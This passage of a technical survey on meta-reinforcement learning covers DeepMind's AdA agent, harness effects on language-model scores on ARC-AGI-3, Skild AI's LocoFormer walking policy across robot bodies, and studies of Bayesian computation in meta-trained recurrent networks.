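Most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy to teach the agent anything, so an automatic curriculum selects among them. Bauer and colleagues tried two versions. The first tests each new task with both AdA and a policy that does nothing, and uses the task for training only if the two scores meet certain conditions. The second, prioritised level replay, keeps an archive of tasks on which AdA has high regret, meaning it earns much less than the best policy could. The best policy is unknown, so the algorithm estimates regret from AdA's prediction errors. Sometimes AdA trains on a task from the archive. Otherwise the algorithm tests a new task and, if its estimated regret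 is higher than the lowest in the archive, replaces that lowest task with the new one.

The archive counts only the last trial of each episode, so it favours tasks that AdA still does badly after several chances to learn the rules and leaves out those that are hard only at first. Both curricula did far better than uniform sampling, and prioritised replay did best, especially when AdA had many trials. Neither curriculum selects for complexity directly, but the selected tasks grew more complex as AdA improved, much as automatic domain randomization widened its ranges for the robot hand.

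AdA's memory is a Transformer-XL, a network that stores its internal states from earlier steps. It uses attention to look up the stored states relevant to the current step, whereas a plain recurrent network has to pack everything it might need into one vector. The network also receives its last action and reward, the visible parts of the rules, and information about the trial and the time. The version trained on single-player tasks has 353 million parameters. It adapts within minutes, but only after training for 100 billion steps, which is more than a century of play at 30 steps per second.

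Large networks were hard to train from scratch. A Transformer with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million when both were trained by reinforcement learning alone. The large network clearly outperformed the small one after training with distillation, in which it also learned to match the action probabilities of a trained 23-million-parameter teacher for the first four billion steps.

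During distillation, the student chooses the actions, and the teacher only supplies the probabilities it would have used after the same history. As in RMA, the student therefore trains on the situations its own actions lead to, including its mistakes. Distillation also helped when teacher and student were the same size and the total experience was equal. Bauer and colleagues suspect that a network trained from scratch forms bad internal representations early on and never fully loses them.

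### What the predictive model is for

AdA also has a small recurrent network that takes the Transformer's output and learns to predict rewards, future returns and AdA's own action probabilities up to four steps ahead. It doesn't predict images or rules.

The training algorithm, called Muesli, uses the model's one-step predictions to estimate how good different actions are, then shifts the policy towards the better ones. When AdA plays, it picks its action from the policy's output, using a slightly delayed copy of the trained network, without making this comparison. AdA therefore looks ahead explicitly only in training, unlike Nagabandi and colleagues' robot, which compared candidate action sequences before every move. The Transformer could still carry out something like a search internally, but we can't tell from the architecture whether it does.

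### Scores on new tasks

The main test used 1,000 held-out tasks. The score is AdA's reward in the last trial, divided by the reward of a copy that trained further on the test tasks. A score of 1 therefore means that AdA matched this copy, which may itself fall well short of perfect play. The score also excludes any reward AdA lost while exploring.

With a single trial, AdA did as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt didn't worsen its first attempt. With more trials, it improved on over 80% of the tasks. The largest gain came from the second trial, but AdA was still improving at 8 and 13 trials, although it never had more than 6 in training.

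AdA stopped improving after 13 trials. Bauer and colleagues then trained it on episodes of up to 24 trials and had it store only some of its past states, so that its memory reached four times as far back. This version kept improving over episodes of more than 30 minutes. The longer memory helped only when training also included longer episodes, because otherwise AdA did not learn to use it.

Bauer and colleagues also compared AdA with human players on 30 hand-written tasks. Both improved over repeated trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the human median, especially over the first few trials. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the researchers also plotted AdA's and the humans' results relative to their own best scores. This plot compares how quickly they improve, but doesn't show any difference in how well they play. The "human-timescale"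 claim in the paper's title is about speed of learning.

The humans solved a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including "Spacer Tool", in which the player has to use one object to move another. That situation almost never arises in XLand's generated tasks. AdA solved "Small Workstation, All Rules Visible", which the humans couldn't, probably because it requires complicated control. Nothing is hidden in that task, so AdA's advantage there has little to do with working out rules.

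These results mostly concern new combinations of familiar elements. The 1,000 test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, filtered only to exclude any that occurred in training. In the payload example, this is like testing a 3.7 kg payload after training on 0 to 5 kg. XLand has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, so AdA can't have memorized the answers, but it trained many times on the same kinds of object, relation and rule. The hand-written tasks depart further from training because people chose them to require particular kinds of adaptation. AdA failed Spacer Tool, the clearest case of a task that training hardly prepared it for.

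Demonstrations helped AdA only partly. In one experiment, a well-trained teacher controlled the avatar during the first trial while AdA watched through its own inputs. Although AdA had never trained on another player's actions, it did better in later trials than it did without the demonstration, but not as well as the teacher. In early tests with human demonstrators, some demonstrations worked very well, but they did not overcome the limits of AdA's training tasks.

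A second version of AdA trained on cooperative games, where the agent also doesn't know what another player will do. It improved with more trials on almost 90% of held-out tasks. Two copies playing together did much better than one copy paired with a partner that acted at random, and within a few trials they often began dividing the work.

### Memory, size and variety

A plain recurrent network as large as AdA's Transformer failed to adapt in XLand. When Bauer and colleagues gave it attention over 64 stored states, one from every eighth step, it reached most of the Transformer's performance. Attention may help because a hidden rule can depend on a single moment, such as two objects touching a minute earlier, and the network can look that moment up if it is stored separately. In a bandit task, by contrast, a few running totals are enough.

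The comparison used one training run per design, though Bauer and colleagues report little variation between runs. Attention made a large difference in this XLand set-up, but a better-tuned recurrent agent might not fail completely. Ni and colleagues found that plain recurrent agents had often done badly because of how researchers implemented them.

Longer memory helped even when the whole episode seemed to fit. Five trials take at most 1,500 steps, but performance over five trials kept rising as the memory grew from 1,800 to 4,200 steps. These memory lengths assume that information passes from layer to layer. In a six-layer network with a memory of 1,800 steps, each layer can attend directly to only the last 300, about one long trial, and information about older events reaches it only through later states. With a memory of 4,200 steps, each layer can attend directly to the last 700.

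Larger networks also did better, with the biggest gains when AdA had many trials and on the tasks where it scored lowest. Bauer and colleagues varied the Transformer from 6 million to 265 million parameters and found that performance rose with size along a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, similar to the scaling laws of language models. That range is only a factor of 44, so extending the line much further would be speculative. The largest network was not always the best choice for a given amount of computing power.

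AdA also did better after training on the pool of 25 billion tasks than on one of 200 million, and the larger of two networks gained more. Even 200 million tasks are far too few to cover XLand, so the gain suggests that a wider sample leads the network towards a more general procedure, though only for the kinds of rule found in XLand. A larger network can be of little use, however, if the world is too simple.

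### In-context agents after AdA

AdA learned from the results of its own actions, but many later agents learn from recorded play, which lets researchers combine data from unrelated environments. In one approach, algorithm distillation, a Transformer learns to continue the records of agents that were improving through reinforcement learning. In another, the decision-pretrained Transformer receives a set of past interactions with a task and learns to predict the right action in a given state.

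*Vintix II* (2026) extends the decision-pretrained Transformer to many domains with continuous actions. It reports that the model adapts to unseen tasks and to changed parameters in familiar environments, and that it performs substantially better on unseen tasks than earlier large action models. *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) presents LDM-v0, which is trained across thousands of simulated environments to predict the actions of strong single-task policies.

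Learning from specialists works less well when an agent must give up immediate reward to gain information. In Wang and colleagues' bandit with an informative arm, an expert who knows the target always pulls it, so a network trained only to predict the expert's actions doesn't learn to pull the informative arm. It would try the other arms one by one, as Thompson sampling does. AdA's objective, like that of RL², rewards using an action to gain information.

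Other researchers have kept reinforcement learning and worked on the agent's memory. In *Memo* (2025), a Transformer agent builds compact representations of its past and consults them across resets, so using long histories takes fewer computing resources. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) trains a Transformer on planning tasks modelled on rodent experiments and examines what the network stores. Its memory holds more than a record of events, because the network also keeps intermediate results of its calculations and retrieves them when it has to decide.

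*Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) analyzes theoretically which learning procedure a Transformer with fixed weights carries out. It studies a narrower problem than AdA's, in which the network estimates the value of a given policy and so doesn't have to decide whether to explore.

### Language models on games without instructions

Hoppmann and Scholz trace the history of meta-RL up to AdA. They observe that large general models increasingly show abilities that once required specially designed training, though it is hard to tell how far this counts as genuine meta-learning. Language models are now the most prominent examples.

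ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests agents on turn-based, two-dimensional games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the actions do, how objects interact and what counts as winning, whereas AdA is given its goal. People can solve all of the games. For each level, the score compares the number of actions a model takes with the median for the human testers who completed that level. A model that solves every level but takes more actions than the median therefore scores below 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

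When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported lower scores for these two newer models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%.

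OpenAI then investigated its model's low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes part of the low score to the harness, the program that connects the model to the game and determines what the model can see from earlier turns. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning but kept the moves and some brief notes. It also deleted the oldest part of the history once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

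OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction, which summarizes old material when the history gets too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI chose these settings and has an interest in a higher score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standard set-up without provider-specific features to keep comparisons fair.

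When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning state between turns and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that are not public, for different settings of how much the model reasons:

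| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The best adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the best Standard run.

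The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain for two months.

By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed scores of 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. The page doesn't state which harness was used, but its figure of 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the adapter run. These newer scores therefore probably shouldn't be compared with Astra's 62.7%. Not every model does well, and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%.

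### What the gap between harnesses suggests about memory

Astra's weights and the games were the same in both tests, so the gap comes from what the harness carried from one turn to the next. Under Flint's definition, the harness is part of the closed loop, and changing it changes the basin. But the Standard harness also provides memory, in the form of notes, so the difference of up to 37 points between the best scores reflects two kinds of memory rather than the total benefit of having memory.

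OpenAI observed that GPT-5.6 Sol thought for a long time before each action and followed more coherent strategies once it could see its earlier reasoning. This may be because a language model without that reasoning has to work out the rules of a game again every turn, which takes effort and may produce a different answer each time. A policy for the plant with the unknown sign could discard its estimate of b after each step and lose nothing in principle, because it could recalculate b from its stored states and actions. Deleting old turns does more damage than deleting reasoning, because the model may lose the only evidence for a rule.

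The adapter both preserves reasoning and changes how the history is kept and summarized. In the lowest row of the table, reasoning effort is set to none, so there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve, but the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. This makes it doubtful that preserved reasoning explains most of the gain, and the handling of history may matter more at that setting. Testing Astra with each feature separately would help settle this. The Standard score is also lower at low effort than at none, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

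Training may also explain the gap. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning kept in the history, and with summaries when the history grows too long, so the Standard harness gives Astra a different form of memory from the one it learned to use. Similarly, a longer memory did not help AdA without longer training episodes. If this mismatch accounts for much of the gap, a model trained to keep its own notes might do far better with the Standard harness, without any more storage.

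Astra's notes described objects, positions, controls and unfinished plans in a shorthand that it made up for each game. In a separate test, with a harness called PRO-LONG that let it run code, it built small programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes and later added others for combat and moving patrols. It wrote another to check its predictions against what happened. This is system identification in which people can read the inferred rules directly instead of probing a network for them. However, Astra and its tools perform the explicit search in these programs together, so it doesn't reveal how the network chooses actions without them.

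The games are new to the model, but developers can study 25 public examples. Later models may have trained on similar games, which would make the hidden ones more familiar than they were in March. ARC Prize also notes that the games have deterministic rules and fixed goals. In such games, one clear observation can establish what an action does in a given situation, whereas a robot estimating friction from noisy sensors has to keep revising its estimate.

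## LocoFormer, one walking policy for many robot bodies

RMA adapts a walking policy to a new load or a slippery floor, but each RMA policy controls only one model of robot. A robot with fewer legs, or with its joints in a different order, needs its own policy. In September 2025, the robotics company Skild AI presented *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025), a single policy that walks with many bodies, including some absent from its training. It is trained like RL² and AdA, with memory kept from one trial to the next, but on robots that must choose an action 50 times per second to stay upright.

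In the notation of the sign example, θ now covers the whole body, including the number of legs, the length of each link and the direction each joint turns.

### Training on generated bodies

A program generates the training robots, which are bipeds, quadrupeds and wheeled versions of both. It varies their joints, the order of the joints along each leg, the masses, the joint limits and the control gains, over much wider ranges than usual. LocoFormer trained on about 100,000 of these robots. Skild AI's blog post *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) puts the simulated experience at about a thousand years.

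None of the generated robots copies a commercial one, and some real robots have features that the program can't produce. For example, the Berkeley Humanoid has slanted axes at two of its hip joints, whereas the generated bipeds have at most one slanted hip axis.

The network outputs a list of target joint angles, with enough entries for the motors of most current legged robots. Each robot uses only the entries for joints it has. The policy receives no description of the body, so it has to infer the body from how the robot responds to commands. The reward increases when the robot stays up and follows a commanded speed and turning rate, and decreases with high torques and jerky movement.

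Training LocoFormer took about 500 times as much computing as training a policy for one robot. A laboratory with ten real robots could train a separate policy for each with a fiftieth of the computing. Liu and colleagues put LocoFormer's training time at only 0.005 days per robot, compared with one day for a single-robot policy, but that average counts all 100,000 generated robots, which nobody will build.

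### A memory that reaches past a fall

LocoFormer uses a Transformer-XL, as AdA does, and divides its history into segments of 128 steps. In each layer, the current step can look up the layer below's stored results for its own segment and for the segment before it. Those stored results already contain information from one segment further back, so every additional layer extends the memory by one segment. With six layers, the memory covers six earlier segments plus the current one:

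(6 + 1) × 128 = 896 steps

896 steps ÷ 50 steps per second ≈ 18 seconds

This is the maximum reach and, as with AdA, most of it is indirect. On a real robot, the network can directly access only the last 2 × 128 − 1 = 255 steps, or 5.1 seconds.

Liu and colleagues say that LocoFormer adapts over times at least two orders of magnitude longer than earlier work, but this is an exaggeration compared with RMA. LocoFormer's 18 seconds is 36 times as long as the half second of history RMA used on the A1, and about 9 times as long as the two seconds or so it used on Cassie.

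As in RL², the training objective covers all the trials in an episode, here with the same body throughout. The policy maximizes the expected value of

Σᵢ Σₜ γ^(t + Hᵢ₋₁) · r(i, t)

where r(i, t) is the reward at step t of trial i, γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and Hᵢ₋₁ is the number of steps in all the earlier trials. Because the sum continues past a fall, the policy gains from remembering which gait made the robot fall.

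Liu and colleagues draw a practice time at random, let the policy fall and restart any number of times within it, and then run a final trial, so the number of trials varies. Training begins with short trials and little practice time, and both increase later.

To save computation, training does not send corrections back into stored segments. The network therefore learns to use the stored results, but training doesn't directly adjust those results to make them more useful in later segments.

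### Ten unseen robots in simulation

Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer on ten existing robot designs it had not been trained on. They ran each design in 1,000 simulated environments with rough ground and strongly randomized dynamics. The score is the distance covered towards a randomly placed goal, scaled from 0 to 1.

| Robot | LocoFormer, at once | LocoFormer, after 5 s of practice | Recurrent network | Told the kinematics, short memory | Trained on this robot |
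|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 (biped) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| H1 (biped) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GR1 (biped) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| TRON1 (biped) | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Berkeley Humanoid (biped) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| A1 (quadruped) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Spot (quadruped) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
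| ANYmal C (quadruped) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| TRON1-W (wheeled) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Go2-W (wheeled) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

LocoFormer comes close to the policies trained on each robot even without practice. Practice helps most on TRON1, which has little time to correct its balance because it has no ankle joints. Without practice, LocoFormer's scores on TRON1 average 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.31, close to the 0.34 expected if every run either reached the goal or made no progress at all. It therefore probably fails outright in about one in eight runs on TRON1 without practice, and in about one in 25 after five seconds of practice. As with AdA, the score leaves out any falls during practice.

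The recurrent network, a GRU trained under the same conditions, covered less than a tenth of the distance on four of the five bipeds. Such a low score suggests it never learned to walk with those bodies, so the result is weak evidence of how well a recurrent network could adapt. LocoFormer uses one network both to choose actions and to predict reward, and Ni and colleagues found that sharing a recurrent network this way can prevent learning altogether. If the GRU was shared in the same way, separate networks might have done much better.

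The policy that was given the robot's kinematics used only the last 64 steps, or 1.3 seconds, of history. It nearly matched or slightly beat LocoFormer on G1, H1, A1 and Spot, and TRON1 alone accounts for almost half of the gap between their averages. The policy may have failed on TRON1 because the robot's description was unlike any in training. The same may have happened to the racing policy that received the features of unusual cars.

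This policy has both more information about the body and a shorter memory than LocoFormer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory length. Training LocoFormer with 64 steps of memory and no description of the body could measure that effect, but Liu and colleagues don't report such a test.

Their test of practice time comes closer. They took robots from the generating program, doubled the randomization ranges used in training, and gave the policy different amounts of practice before measuring how long it stayed up in a 6-second run. They ran 50,000 episodes for each amount of practice. All four types of robot stayed up longer with more practice, and the policy kept improving over several seconds. The network is the same throughout, so differences in architecture or training can't explain the gain. If the measured run starts from a reset, as trials do in training, a better starting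 position can't explain it either.

Doubling the ranges puts nearly every test robot outside the training range on at least one parameter. With only five parameters, drawn uniformly and independently, the chance that all of them lie within the original ranges is 1 in 32. But these are larger changes to parameters that already varied in training, like the 8 kg payload after training on 0 to 5 kg. The real-robot demonstrations included other kinds of changes.

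### Locked knees, stilts and cut legs

Liu and colleagues ran the same policy on four Unitree robots: the humanoids G1 and H1, the four-legged Go2, and the Go2-W, which has wheels on its feet. They then changed the robots' bodies in several ways.

While a Go2 was walking, one of its knees was locked by overriding the joint's target angle. The robot tipped forward, shifted its weight back onto the other three legs, and walked again after 2 to 3 seconds. Training included no three-legged robots.

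In one LocoFormer test, control of the Go2-W's wheels was cut off while the robot was rolling. It switched to walking and went back to rolling when the wheels worked again.

Stilts made the robot's legs far longer relative to its body than they were in training. The robot took a few unstable steps before its gait became regular.

Removing the robot's lower legs left it with four fewer joints. At first it only stepped in place, but then it began to move forward with large swings of its thighs. This took 7 to 8 seconds according to the paper's text and Skild AI's post, but tens of seconds according to a figure caption in the paper.

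LocoFormer also controlled a Go2 walking on its hind legs, which have no ankle motors and each touch the ground at a single point. The robot fell in the first trial. In the third it walked stably, even when pushed or loaded with extra weight. Skild AI attributes the first fall to the policy controlling the robot as if it were a small humanoid with proper feet, but gives no measurement to support this.

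These demonstrations show that the policy can recover from each change, but neither the paper nor the company's post reports how many times it succeeded or failed. This matters most for the two-legged test, because a policy that learned nothing from its falls but had a one-in-three chance of staying up each time would succeed at least once in three trials about 70% of the time. Repeating the whole sequence, with the memory erased between trials in half of the repeats, would show whether remembering the falls helped. For now, the better evidence for learning across trials is the simulated TRON1, which failed in early trials and learned to balance by the fourth.

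The *LocoFormer* project page (2025) also reports that, with some difficult bodies, the policy may not adapt quickly enough to a sudden change, partly because each robot's body stayed the same throughout a training episode. The locked knee and the disabled wheels are therefore new to the policy both as faults and as mid-run changes. Two or three seconds after the knee locks, about half of the 255 steps that the network can look up directly still come from the intact robot. The network has to act on the recent half, though training never rewarded it for discarding evidence about an earlier body.

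The project page and the company's post both compare LocoFormer with a specialist policy trained for one robot. Under the specialist policy, the robot flipped over when its lower legs were cut off. That policy had not been trained on other bodies and had no long memory, so its failure doesn't show which of these LocoFormer needed.

### What the network's internal states show

Liu and colleagues looked for signs that LocoFormer identifies which body it is controlling. They recorded the average output of the network's second layer in 4,096 simulated runs with four humanoid variants. The outputs were similar for all four during the first second, then diverged, and by 5 seconds they formed a separate cluster for each body. Liu and colleagues conclude that the policy builds a stable representation of its body as it moves.

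The clusters could also have a simpler cause. As with the robot hand, even an untrained network might retain enough information about its inputs to separate the bodies. The inputs may also identify the body directly, because a robot that lacks a joint leaves an entry in the joint list unused. If unused entries always hold the same filler value, they show from the first step which joints are missing.

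*PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) and *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (Xue, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also found clusters in policies that receive a description of the robot as input and so have no need to infer the body. The gradual separation in LocoFormer is therefore more informative than the clusters themselves, since it suggests that information about the body builds up from experience. One could test whether the policy uses this information to walk by replacing the memory of a run on one humanoid with the memory of a run on another, then checking whether the robot starts to move as if it had the other body.

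### Later tests and rival policies

No independent group appears to have published a test of LocoFormer itself. An unofficial version on PyPI, a public library of Python software, is marked as work in progress and includes no results.

*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* offers the closest comparison. In simulation, it compares a policy modelled on LocoFormer, which maps history straight to actions, with a method that first estimates the robot's joint ranges and trunk mass from 0.4 seconds of history. The method that estimates these properties generally did better when the body differed from normal. However, the test leaves out both main features of LocoFormer, because all the bodies were variants of one robot, the Go2, and the LocoFormer-style policy apparently saw only a short history.

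The paper also measured how much history the estimate needs. The error was lowest with about 50 steps, or one second, and more history helped little or made the estimate worse. An 18-second memory would probably be unnecessary for estimating two kinds of change on a familiar robot.

The same paper does give success rates on a real robot, with ten trials per condition. With the joints of one leg restricted to 30% of their range, the adaptive policy succeeded in eight trials and the non-adaptive one in two. The adaptive policy succeeded in three trials when the joints were restricted to 10% of their range and in five with a 5 kg payload. The non-adaptive policy failed every trial in both of these conditions. A successful run would look much the same on video under any of the three conditions, so a video of one run can't show how often a policy succeeds.

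In PolyMorph, Oh and colleagues give the policy the robot's description file, which lists its links, joints and masses, so the policy doesn't have to infer the body. A Transformer treats each joint and its attached link as a unit, and restricts the exchange of information between units according to how the robot is put together. A GRU summarizes recent sensor readings. Training took 2.7 days on one graphics card.

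Oh and colleagues tested PolyMorph on a 50-metre outdoor route with slopes and steps. It completed all 20 runs on four legs, all 20 on three legs and 9 of 10 on two. It completed 7 of 10 runs with a three-legged arrangement left out of training, and failed when a foot caught on a branch or a raised edge. In the three-legged runs the disabled leg stayed attached with its joints locked, much like the Go2's locked knee. But PolyMorph had trained on other three-legged robots, and a description file gave it the robot's layout from the start. If a knee locked in mid-run, that file would be wrong until something updated it. Oh and colleagues say that PolyMorph generalizes reliably only within the range of bodies covered in training.

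The policy from Xue and colleagues receives a map of how the robot's joints connect and only the last five steps of history. In simulation, it kept all 12 unseen humanoids upright and earned about 85% as much reward as policies trained on each robot. It also controlled seven real humanoids without further training. When told to walk at 0.6 m/s, they deviated from that speed by 0.06 to 0.13 m/s on average. A policy evidently doesn't need a long memory to make a new humanoid walk if it is given this map. The tests don't include faults that occur mid-run, where memory would probably matter more.

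### More bodies or better training

The variety of training bodies, rather than long memory, could explain much of LocoFormer's success. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (Ai et al., 2025) found that policies generalize better to unseen robots as the number of training robots grows. Policies trained on few bodies can generalize poorly. *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025) trained policies on six of seven humanoids to stand up after a fall, then tested them on the one left out. They succeeded 72% of the time when that robot was Wolfgang, but between 17% and 42% for each of the other six. Standing up is a different task from walking, so these figures aren't directly comparable with LocoFormer's.

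The realism of the training robots also matters. Xue and colleagues generate robots with physically possible masses and inertias. When they instead approximated each body part as a simple box, the policy worked only on a few humanoids similar to those in training.

*MorFiC* (Mishra, Raj and colleagues, 2026) identifies another obstacle: the critic, a network that predicts future reward during training. The algorithm reinforces actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. Suppose the same posture leads to a future reward of 10 on a light robot and 2 on a heavy one. A critic that can't distinguish the two robots learns to predict the average, 6, so even ordinary actions look good on the light robot and bad on the heavy one.

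MorFiC uses a description of the body to change how the critic processes its other inputs, instead of just adding the description as another input. Mishra and colleagues trained a policy on randomized variants of a single robot, the Go2, for about two hours, then tested it on other quadrupeds at a commanded speed of 2 m/s. On the AlienGo it reached 1.98 m/s, while three versions with ordinary critics, trained on the same randomized bodies, reached at most 0.64 m/s. The MorFiC policy reached only about 0.2 m/s on the B1 and the ANYmal C.

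The same Transformer produces LocoFormer's actions and its predictions of reward, so both can depend on information about the body in its history. Part of the benefit of memory may therefore come from better reward predictions during training. An experiment could separate this benefit from adaptation on the robot by always giving the critic a description of the body and varying only the memory available for choosing actions.

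## Recurrent agents whose inner workings were decoded

The studies of the robot hand and LocoFormer show that a network's memory contains information about its body or surroundings, but not how the network calculates with that information. Researchers have learned more about the calculations in a few small recurrent agents by choosing tasks where the ideal calculation is known, or where a plan has an obvious form, and looking for that calculation or plan in the network's internal states. Some of these agents keep a running tally of evidence, roughly as a Bayesian statistician would. Others, trained on a puzzle in which nothing is hidden, use their memory to work out a sequence of moves.

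### How training leads to Bayesian predictions

The best policy that an agent like RL² could learn is Bayes-optimal for its training tasks. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain how ordinary training can produce such a policy although nobody programs Bayes' rule into the network.

Prediction is the simplest case. Each training episode draws a parameter θ, such as the bias of a coin, and generates a sequence of observations from it. Without access to θ, the network predicts each observation before seeing it, and its loss is −log of the probability it gave to the actual observation.

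Suppose there are 1,000 episodes. In half of them the coin lands heads 80% of the time, and in the other half 20%. The first toss comes up heads in about 400 + 100 = 500 episodes. Among those 500, the second toss comes up heads in about 320 + 20 = 340. After one head, the network's input is the same in all 500 episodes, so its average loss is lowest if it predicts heads with probability 340/500 = 0.68.

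Bayes' rule gives the same answer. One head raises the probability of the first kind of coin from 0.5 to 0.8, and (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68. The sampling has done the update, because coins that favour heads are over-represented among the episodes that began with heads. In general, the loss is lowest when the network predicts

P(next | history) = Σ over θ of P(θ | history) × P(next | θ, history).

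Decisions are harder because the agent's own actions affect what it observes and there is no optimal policy to copy. Ortega and colleagues describe two ways to train a network. One is to have it imitate experts who know θ, which produces Thompson sampling. The other is to train it on total reward, as in RL², which can produce the Bayes-optimal policy.

The argument holds only if the true situation is among those that training covered, the memory is large enough, and training finds the minimum. Even then, the network's response to histories that never occurred in training, especially longer ones, depends on how well it generalizes.

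### A coin predictor with two counts

If the coin's bias is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best prediction after h heads and t tails is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2). This is the formula from the three-pull bandit, with heads and tails in place of wins and losses. The predictor needs to store only the two counts, and it adds 1 to one of them after each toss:

| Tosses so far | State (h, t) | Probability of heads next |
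|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1/2 |
| Heads | (1, 0) | 2/3 |
| Heads, tails | (1, 1) | 1/2 |
| Heads, tails, heads | (2, 1) | 3/5 |

The sequence tails, heads, heads also leads to (2, 1), since the order makes no difference. The roughly two million possible sequences of up to 20 tosses lead to only 231 pairs of counts.

Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM with 20 units on sequences of ten tosses, then plotted its memory along the two directions in which it varied most. The points formed a lattice that closely resembled the grid of counts, although the training objective doesn't include counts. The objective also doesn't require the network to merge equivalent histories, so a trained network often stores more than it needs, and two training runs can produce different arrangements.

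### Comparing trained networks with exact Bayesian agents

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) measured how closely meta-trained agents match the exact Bayesian solution on 14 tasks where that solution is known. Ten were prediction tasks with coins, three-sided dice, and numbers drawn from exponential or normal distributions. The other four were two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and they trained ten networks per task.

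They first compared the networks' behaviour with the exact agent's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence for predictions, which is zero when two forecasts are identical. On the uniform coin task, the divergence summed over 20 tosses was typically 3.178 before training and 0.006 after. On the bandits, the trained networks earned almost the same reward as the exact agent.

Two agents can behave alike while calculating differently, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared internal states:

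1. They gave both agents the same history and recorded the state of each after every step.
2. They reduced the network's memory, which has 64 numbers for prediction and 512 for bandits, to the few directions in which it varied most. They kept as many directions as the Bayesian state has numbers, which is between two and four.
3. They trained a small translator network to convert one agent's states into the other's, once in each direction.
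4. On new histories, they checked whether the translated states were accurate and whether the second agent, working from a translated state, produced the same output as the first.

Translating from the network to the Bayesian agent worked almost perfectly. For the coin, one can read two counts from the network's memory, put them into the formula and get almost the same prediction as the network's.

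The reverse translation, from a Bayesian state to the network's memory, was much less reliable. The table gives the remaining gap in output for some tasks. The gap is measured as divergence for predictions and as lost reward for bandits, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Coin, uniform bias | 0.152 | 0.030 |
| Three-sided die, uniform prior | 0.176 | 0.010 |
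| Normal distribution, low noise | 1.277 | 0.746 |
| Bandit, rewards of 0 or 1 | 0.045 | 0.104 |
| Bandit, normally distributed rewards (wide prior) | 0.438 | 0.430 |

Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the network keeps separate memory states for histories that the Bayesian agent treats as the same, such as heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. If so, a pair of counts doesn't determine which network state to restore. Their method may also contribute to the gap. When they put a state into the network, they set the other directions of its memory to their average values. Those directions account for only 3% to 12% of the variation, but the network's output may depend on them.

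The near-perfect translation from network to Bayesian agent is weaker evidence than it seems that the two use the same calculation. An untrained recurrent network already turns almost every history into a distinct memory state, so a flexible translator can recover the counts from those states too. On the bandit with rewards of 0 or 1, the error in the translated states was 0.036 before training and 0.023 after. On another bandit, it rose from 0.028 to 0.040. If the counts can be recovered even without training and the trained network behaves like the Bayesian agent, its outputs will match after translation whatever calculation it uses.

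Training reduced the same error more for the coin, from 0.343 to 0.031, and also improved the reverse translation. This is fairly convincing evidence that the coin predictor learned to keep Bayesian counts. For the bandits, the evidence is stronger for Bayes-optimal behaviour than for any particular mechanism.

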